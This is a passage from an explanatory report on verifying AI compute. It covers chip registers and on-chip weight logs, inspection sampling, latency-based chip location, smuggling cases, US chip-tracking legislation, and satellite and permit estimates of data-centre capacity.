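Chips usually become untraceable after the first or second sale. Each dealer knows whom it bought from and whom it sold to, but nobody has a record of the whole chain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). His explanation fits how the industry sells servers, though it was also convenient for him.

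### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's paper, written at Harvard, sets out a three-part system that would close these gaps and also check what the chips had been used for. A company could use the system to prove to its government, or one government to prove to another, that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules.

The first is a register of chip owners. Inspectors would monitor production at the factories that can make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Every wafer, and later every chip, would always have a documented holder, and the last holder would be responsible if it went missing. The register would link each chip's serial number to its final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Shavit suggests that a group of governments run the register, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its member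 states.

The second part is a log on the chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work and copy the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash, a short code that in practice only those exact weights could produce, and save it where the owner could not change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict the next copy could load harmless weights just before it.

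The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so the owner's trade secrets stay private. But if an inspector finds a hash, the owner has to account for it with a training transcript, made up of the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. The two sides would load the transcript onto computers that both trust and that have no outside connection. They would then repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results roughly matched the transcript.

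The third part is physical inspection of a random sample of chips. Shavit accepts that a determined owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features. But most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector could find the damage. The inspector would also read the log and check that the serial number was the one requested, which would show that the owner still had the chip. Owners who did not want inspectors in their data centres could send the servers to a neutral site.

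Shavit presents this as a list of problems to solve, and the transcripts are the hardest. Researchers have already found ways to fool earlier methods of checking a training history, and nobody has proved that a secure method exists. Many older chips lack the security features that the logs need. Firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need exemptions. The register needs much less new technology. Shavit describes it as a natural extension of the tracking that companies already do to comply with export controls.

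### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share *d* of the chips in a register are missing from where they should be. An inspector who picks one at random finds it in place with probability 1 − *d*. If the inspector checks *n* chips, the probability that all of them are in place is (1 − *d*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

*P(at least one missing) = 1 − (1 − d)^n*

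Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of checks needed for 95% confidence, which is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *d*), or close to 3 ÷ *d* when *d* is small. The following table applies this formula to a register of 20 million chips, about the world's stock at the end of 2025 if every chip were an H100.

| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 29 |
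| 1% | 200,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.08% | 16,000 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 29,956 |

About 300 checks are enough to detect that 1% of the chips are missing, and about 3,000 to detect 0.1%. But 0.1% of 20 million chips is 20,000, more than the 10^26 FLOP example needs. A register could therefore be 99.9% accurate while enough chips for a very large training run were missing.

The inspections would need few staff. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so three or four people could do the sampling for a run of that size. A tip that pointed to one owner would reduce the work further, since 18 checks would be enough to detect that 16,000 of a company's 100,000 chips were missing.

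Innocent errors in the register make diversion harder to detect. Chips break, move between buildings and sit in warehouses, and clerks mistype serial numbers. Suppose the register were wrong about 0.5% of chips for such reasons. Three thousand checks would then turn up about 15 discrepancies in a normal year and about 18 in a year when somebody had also diverted 0.1% of the stock. Chance could easily produce a difference of three. Using only the totals to distinguish the two cases, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 59,000 checks. A staff of 60 could still do this, but it would be better to investigate each discrepancy or keep a more accurate register.

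The formula also assumes that the register lists every chip. Sampling from the register would not find a batch that a factory never reported, which is why Shavit proposes tracking chips from the production line.

Shavit's own calculation instead covers registered chips that are in the right place but have taken part in a forbidden run. An inspector who picks such a chip will catch the violation only if the chip saved a copy of the weights during the relevant period. Shavit therefore replaces *d* with the share of chips that took part multiplied by the probability that a chip saved at least one copy. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, that probability is 95%.

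Shavit calculates that to detect a year-long run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP with 90% confidence, inspectors would need 60 checks a year at an owner with 100,000 H100s, or about 6,000 for a stock of 10 million. Both figures assume that the chips work at full speed. Detecting a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 checks, or about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of checks grows in proportion to the stock. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a run that stopped just after crossing it would leave almost no incriminating copies.

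### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Inspectors can't check every site, so several proposals would have chips report their own location. Satellite positioning works poorly because data centres block the signals and a chip has no aerial. The usual alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key, a number stored in its hardware, and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that key, and measures the time taken. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance from the server has an upper limit:

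*maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2*

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must make a round trip, so each millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometres to the maximum possible distance. Light moves at about two thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which reduces the figure to about 100 kilometres. A cautious inspector would use the 150-kilometre figure, since part of the route may not be fibre.

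If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out the Chinese mainland and Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The same reply to a server in Taiwan wouldn't rule out the mainland, which is only about 130 kilometres away at the narrowest point of the strait. To do that, the reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond. The method can often confirm which country or region a chip is in, but not which building.

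Delays in network equipment loosen the distance limit because they add to the reply time. If a chip 200 kilometres away takes 10 milliseconds to reply, the timing shows only that it is within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence that a chip has moved, and no reply may just mean that the machine is switched off or disconnected. Using more servers in different directions narrows the possible location, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each server.

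If someone copied the key out of the chip, a different device could give the right answer from the approved location. The same weakness led Shavit to combine electronic logs with physical inspections.

In 2026 there was still disagreement over whether chipmakers could track chips at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in one bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

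Nvidia's later actions partly support Foster. In 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which estimates where chips are from communication delays and telemetry (data that servers report about their own operation). On 30 November 2026 it began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to install the software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect hardware on site after delivery, but it has not said what would happen to customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

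Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a substantial trial but only about 1.5% of the 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's published figures also omit the error rate, which matters more than the number of installations. Wrongly flagging 1% of 100,000 chips would give investigators 1,000 false leads.

### Smuggling to China as a test

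Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Enforcing those restrictions is the closest thing there is to a real trial of chip tracking, with large sums at stake and people trying to evade the rules.

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s, 140,000 would be enough for eight simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 would be too few for one. So after more than two years of export controls, outside experts could not tell whether smugglers had supplied even one large training cluster.

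The prosecutions give firmer numbers, but only for the cases investigators found. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. A government minister said the investigation had started with an anonymous tip.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people who ran a small company in California. Export records showed shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but prosecutors said the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced that December, a company owner pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Investigators found more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China.

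Financial records were important in both American cases because they let investigators compare the payer with the supposed customer. Buyers at this scale also can't easily avoid leaving such records, because 16,000 H100s at $25,000 each cost $400 million, which is hard to pay without a bank. Companies that borrow against their chips leave further records, because a lender wants to know what it could seize if the borrower defaulted. However, bank records don't show where the hardware went, and an investigator may need a court order or a foreign government's help to see them.

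In the largest case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC's reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At $25,000 a chip, that sum would buy 100,000 chips, but the actual number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. If the charges are correct, one group moved as many chips as some estimates give for a whole year of smuggling.

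The case of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion of smuggling. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether the company had smuggled Nvidia chips, then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite reporting by the *New York Times*. Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some inspections of shipments, according to *The Korea Times*. On 23 November 2026, nearly a year after the handover, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Three 90-day training runs could have fitted between the handover and the listing.

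The allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company and was still investigating. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he did tell senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

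In the cases whose origins are public, the leads were a tip, a mismatched payment or a blocked inspection. These cases suggest that counting chips would work best alongside ordinary detective work, though they don't show how useful a registry would be, since nobody has had one to try. Under Shavit's scheme, refusing an inspection would itself count against the owner, whereas Nvidia, as a private company, could only stop selling.

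Some Chinese companies get computing power without smuggling chips by renting it from data centres in other countries. The chips remain with their registered owner at the approved address, so even a perfect location check would find nothing wrong. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this gap. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a related restriction on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Tracking has to cover who uses a chip as well as where it is, and cloud companies hold the information about users in their customer accounts.

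### US rules on chip location in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, Congress was still debating whether to require chip tracking. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in amended form in March 2026. Supporters hope to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group that favours tighter rules saw as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

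House leaders of both parties have said they support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. But a year earlier, another chip export proposal, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the final text after Huang met President Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the bill as allowing software, hardware or physical measures, including a "periodic" audit at the customer's site. The department would choose among them, so the law might never require a chip to respond to a signal.

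Rehman points out that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, but the sampling formula assumes that the owner can neither know which chips the inspector will choose nor prepare for the visit. More advanced mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

A less prominent clause would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. These records would be the beginning of a registry, but they would leave out the chips in American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power. A foreign government checking American compliance with a treaty would learn almost nothing from them.

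### Objections to tracking

Cloud companies treat the size and location of their clusters as commercial secrets, and a registry would put them all in one place. Shavit proposes collecting as little information as possible. The inspector sees hashes rather than models, owners can remove storage drives before sending a server for inspection, and the rules exclude personal computers and gaming chips. Reply times also reveal fairly little, because they give only a maximum distance. Telemetry could reveal more, such as how busy a customer's servers are, so Fleet Intelligence raises a bigger privacy problem than a simple signed reply would. The registry itself would still need strong security and legal limits on its use.

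Foreign buyers may suspect that if an American company can check a chip's location, it can also switch the chip off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors. A location check doesn't require a remote off switch, but customers can't easily confirm that there isn't one. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the chip's security hardware so that outsiders can examine it. This would help, but buyers would still have to trust that the chip they received matched the published design.

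The semiconductor industry's main objection is that tracking would reduce its sales abroad. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told Congress that better checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, Sputnik reports. They acknowledged that they would profit from the law, but the chipmakers have an equally obvious interest in opposing it. The three companies' argument is strongest for countries where the United States is reluctant to allow exports at all, since buyers there may prefer a tracked chip to none. It is weaker where buyers have a good alternative, as they do in China, where Huawei already sells its own chips.

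## Finding data centres in satellite images and building permits

A registry is reliable only if the companies and governments that fill it in report accurately. A government that doesn't trust another country's records can instead look for the buildings that house the chips, estimate how much power each one supplies to its computers, and work out how many chips that power would run. Private researchers can do the same with commercial satellite images.

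Epoch AI does this work and publishes its calculations for each site. By late November 2026, its database covered 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips, share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres. The buildings don't have to be networked, so a site in the database is not always a single cluster.

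### How researchers find a site

The search usually starts with text, because there is too much land to check in satellite images. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases. The *New York Times* alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, its researchers looked through images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there resembled an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find sites by chance, as when they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft one while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

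Data centres and warehouses look alike from above because both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, are container-like boxes in a row along the walls. There is also normally a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often in its own building. Many factories have one of these features, but few ordinary buildings have all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained image analyst, notes that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

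How much an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Recognising generators and substations takes pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the small fans on some cooling units takes 30 centimetres or less. According to the Federation, images that sharp cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which is affordable for a known site but not for a whole country.

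Some AI data centres don't look like typical ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's description of Prometheus as a mixture of weatherproof tents, space in shared data centres and Meta's usual buildings. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover that design. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips produce more heat per square metre, but for now the gap matters because Amazon is one of the largest chip owners in the world.

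### What permits add

American developers have to apply to local authorities for permits covering construction, water use and air pollution, and many authorities put the documents online. Air permits are especially useful because the applications list the number and capacity of the site's diesel backup generators. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak demand, so forty generators of 2.5 megawatts each would suggest a 100-megawatt data centre.

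That rule of thumb is becoming less reliable. Some sites have much less backup capacity than their peak demand, and Epoch AI says this is increasingly true of the largest ones. An analyst who only added up generator capacity would therefore tend to underestimate power demand at the sites that matter most.

Permit files can also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, which photographs don't show. They can reveal a planned site before construction starts. However, companies change their plans. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt of facility power the following May. A year later, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's database, and the fifth-largest had only 473 megawatts. Even with a generous allowance for overheads, Prometheus's facility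 power must have been well below a gigawatt.

Construction itself gives more dependable warning. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building opened in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Few sites take that long now, but even xAI, on an unusually fast schedule, planned to take twelve months to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt. A training run may last only three months, but construction takes long enough that an observer who checks a known site a few times a year would normally see the building long before a run could start in it.

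### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove it. This makes cooling capacity a good guide to IT power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. An analyst enters the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, and the model gives the heat that each unit can remove, in megawatts. The next two steps are:

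*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1, because lighting and power supplies also give off heat that the cooling system has to remove. To get from IT power to computing capacity, Epoch AI then uses:

*chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

*H100-equivalents = chips × top speed per chip ÷ (1.979×10^15 FLOP/s)*

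The server overhead is a whole AI server's power divided by the power of its AI chips alone, and is about 1.8 for an H100 server. The IT overhead is 1.14, as in the earlier power formula.

Suppose an image shows 30 cooling units and the model assigns each a capacity of 1.5 megawatts, for a total of 45 megawatts. With a cooling overhead of 1.1 (a round number for illustration), the IT power is about 41 megawatts. An H100 with its share of the server and network equipment needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so the building could run about 28,000 of them. That is about 12,000 more than the 10^26 FLOP run would need to finish in 90 days.

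The last two formulas require the type of chip in the building, which photographs taken from outside don't show. Sometimes the company has announced it. Otherwise, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes they reached the building about three months after their sale. For example, it would expect a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 to contain Nvidia's B200s.

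Assumptions about chips can affect the estimate of a building's computing capacity more than the fan count does. Epoch AI assigns each building at Google Omaha the same IT power, 79 megawatts, but it credits the first, from April 2024, with 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, from June 2026, with 111,000. It expects a fifth building in 2028 to have about 400,000. Almost all of this tenfold difference comes from assumptions about Google's chips.

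The method is also not fully independent of the ownership figures. Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and its figures for Amazon also draw partly on its data-centre work. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of each dataset to estimate the other. Even so, if the ownership and data-centre totals for these two companies agree, one does not independently confirm the other.

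### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has learned a site's true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimate was almost exactly right in both. One is a building at Google Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by industry rules of thumb.

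This close match confirms the cooling capacity but not the power of the computers. At 79 megawatts of IT power per building, the towers could remove more than two and a half times as much heat as the computers produce. An analyst who estimated IT power by dividing the cooling capacity by a small overhead would have greatly overestimated it. Operators install spare cooling for hot days and breakdowns, which may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI therefore compares the cooling with other evidence where it can when estimating IT power.

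In other cases Epoch AI has compared the model with a reference value, such as an IT power estimate from a known number of chips. The model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of those values. The errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data, so the model would probably be less accurate on new sites. A further analysis gives a more cautious figure, suggesting that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means 71 to 140. If the 80% holds across the database, the estimates for about 19 of the 96 sites have larger errors. In principle, the specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two, because the same equipment can run at different operating points.

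Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Some report the power directly, while others are estimates from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. Agreement to within 40% is reassuring, though the sources may not all be independent. The developer, Crusoe, published the site's power capacity and its number of chips in the same report, so any error or exaggeration there could have affected the comparison twice.

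The biggest published error came when Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which use water to carry away a lot of heat per fan. Their model therefore estimated the building's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts realised something was wrong because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. A smaller error, such as one that raised an estimate by half, would be much easier to miss.

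Errors like these are partly why some researchers doubt the value of satellite images for tracking compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract from images. They are right about chip type, but Epoch AI's later power estimates are better than their argument would suggest, at least for large sites with visible cooling. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is too rough to enforce a precise limit on cluster size, but it is easily good enough to tell a 30-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one.

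### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, or around 15%. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44%, across 86 sites. On 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The share barely rose over those seven weeks even though Epoch AI added sites, presumably because manufacturers were delivering new chips almost as fast as Epoch AI could find them.

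The interval is wide because coverage is one estimate divided by another. The capacity of the listed sites depends on fan counts and guesses about chips, and the world total depends on company accounts. The true share could be less than a third or more than three quarters. The world's stock is on track to reach 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At the central estimate of coverage, well over ten million of those would be at sites the database does not list.

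Most of these chips are probably unmapped rather than hidden. Epoch AI largely leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it works through candidates roughly in order of size, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It includes planned sites only once construction has started. Its sources are also best for the United States, where news reports and online permits are plentiful. Elsewhere, the rules on publishing permits vary, and a site may have no comparable records. Owners whose sites nobody has mapped yet, such as smaller cloud companies, could account for a large part of the remainder.

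Epoch AI acknowledges that it often misses sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Analysts are less likely to discover these sites because they attract less press coverage and may occupy part of an existing building. Small sites also get less attention once analysts know about them, since an hour spent on a gigawatt campus adds more to the total than an hour spent on a 20-megawatt hall.

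A 100-megawatt site is large for monitoring training, since it could hold around 50,000 H100s, three times the number in the 10^26 FLOP example. The database is designed to account for as much of the world's compute as possible, which is sensible for studying the industry. But an inspector who wanted to rule out a forbidden run would also need to search smaller sites.

### Searching automatically for smaller sites

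Software can search satellite images for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report on an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, which the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The change around 10 megawatts makes physical sense because large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings of that size rarely have such towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey that found cooling towers on 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres but on only 3% of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data centre typically uses air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that serve hospitals, hotels and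 supermarkets, so even a well-trained classifier has little to distinguish it by.

The evidence is thin, though. Four sites are enough to show that the classifier can fail below 10 megawatts, but not where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts it starts to work. Koopmanschap and Barten give the success rate for larger sites, but not how many sites they tested. That number matters because if the classifier had found 20 sites out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), compared with at most 3% if it had found 100 out of 100. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

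A high detection rate is also of limited use without a low rate of false alarms. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. If a classifier examined a million large buildings, found all of these data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. At least seven out of every eight buildings on its list would be something else. Analysts would still have to check the list for generators and permits, which they could do in a few months.

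The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic, warning that even very large data centres may look too generic to find without a lead. It regards automated detection as mostly an idea for the future. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because Clymer's result concerns whether a program recognises a data centre in a picture, while the Federation has in mind a search across a whole country, where false alarms and the cost of sharp images matter much more.

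The 30-megawatt site from the opening example is three times as large as anything in the range where Clymer's classifier failed, but less than a third of the size below which Epoch AI often misses sites. Public evidence suggests that a systematic search could find it, but doesn't show that anyone has done one.

### Comparing pictures with promises

Satellite images are more reliable when analysts already know where to look and want to check a company's public statements. The Federation's study tests this at two sites. Its author had helped Epoch AI annotate images, so the study isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's method, but the comparisons with company statements are the study's own.

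In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, to open in the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images were consistent with the company's statement that work on the ground had begun. But on 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, although an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In the April announcement, it also moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, which was much more plausible than the original date, given the images.

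According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. An analyst with only the permits would have missed more than half of them. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines and obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

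Colossus also shows how rough a capacity estimate can be when a site mixes cooling equipment. It uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and according to the Federation, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts, which the local utility's statements supported, so the top of the range was two thirds too high.

### Heat from satellites and drones

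Ordinary photographs show whether a data centre has been built more clearly than whether it is running. Thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation from warm surfaces, can help to distinguish a running data centre from one that is still waiting for its chips. They also work at night.

*SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, which the satellite company SatVu released in January 2026. The image shows distinct warm areas at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu said that the pattern showed which parts of the site were active and which were idle, and that a future group of satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day. These are a seller's claims about its own product, and the article does not compare them with the site's records.

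Each pixel in the image covers 3.5 metres. That is sharp for a thermal image from space, but more than ten times coarser than the photographs Epoch AI uses to count fans. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across would span less than two pixels, so thermal images are better suited to showing which cooling units are working than to identifying them. Estimating megawatts from the heat would also be hard, because wind, weather and evaporation all affect how warm the equipment looks.

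Heat can show that a building full of computers is working, but not what the computers are for. Bitcoin miners, like those at the site SatVu chose, use specialised chips that cannot train AI models but turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do.

Drones can get closer than satellites. They can photograph a building from the side and resolve details of a few centimetres, so they could settle a question like the one at Fairwater. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell whether a site is running and to identify its cooling and power equipment. But someone has to fly the drone near the building, and another government can refuse access to its airspace, so drones are most useful where the observer already has permission to fly.

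### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's best-documented test of what outsiders can learn about data centres abroad is a Huawei site at Horinger, near Hohhot in northern China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on satellite images, company disclosures and announcements by local officials, because there were no American-style permits to draw on.

Construction began in October 2023 in three zones. Two later gained the heavy cooling that AI chips need, but the third did not, so Epoch AI left it out of its estimate. To work out when each building started running, the analysts looked for small signs of activity. In an image from 11 June 2025, some of the cooling-tower fans on the first building had coloured smears. These indicated that the fans were turning, because many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different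 place in each. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above the same building. Another building had its cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May, its fans were turning too and cars were parked in front.

These clues make ordinary photographs more useful for monitoring a working site than the Federation suggests, since the only sign of continuing activity it mentions, more or less, is parked vehicles. But the photographs are taken only occasionally, and a turning fan shows that a building needs cooling at that moment without proving that every rack inside is full or busy.

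By August 2026, three buildings at Horinger were running. Epoch AI estimates that they have 170 megawatts of IT power and Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It puts this at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, using the database's figure of 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The share would be about 5% using the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

The two sites differ less in power. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of IT power, but each megawatt provides only about 40% as much computing capacity as at Colossus 2, because Horinger's Ascend chips do less work per unit of electricity. The images alone could not have shown which chips Horinger uses, so an analyst who measured the cooling correctly but assumed the same chips as at Colossus 2 would have estimated about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

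The forecasts for the site depend even more on official sources. Around 23 September 2026, a local government announced that another building had passed a completion stage. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to open in late December. A further building, which Epoch AI assumes will start operating in February 2028, can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI reduced that number to about 76,000 because roughly 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use. The area-wide average is a weak guide to a single building, which could turn out to be full or half empty.

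A site with 7% of the largest American data centre's capacity is still large enough for serious training. If Huawei networked all three buildings into one cluster and achieved 40% of the chips' advertised speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Both conditions are uncertain, and satellite images cannot show whether either is met.

Horinger was fairly easy for Epoch AI to find because construction started after an official ceremony and local authorities reported on its progress. The case shows that analysts can estimate the size of a known Chinese data centre and follow its construction without permits. For an unannounced site, they would first have to find the cooling towers in satellite images.

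## What electricity use reveals

Electricity suppliers know the address of every data centre on the grid and measure how much power it uses. A government with access to their records could find the largest users by sorting customers by consumption, rather than searching satellite images for cooling towers. It would be harder to work out which of these users were training AI models.

### A load that barely changes at night

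A data centre full of busy chips draws almost as much power at night as during the day, whereas an office block's demand rises in the morning and falls in the evening. Koopmanschap and Barten write that an inspector would look for this high, continuous load in utility records.

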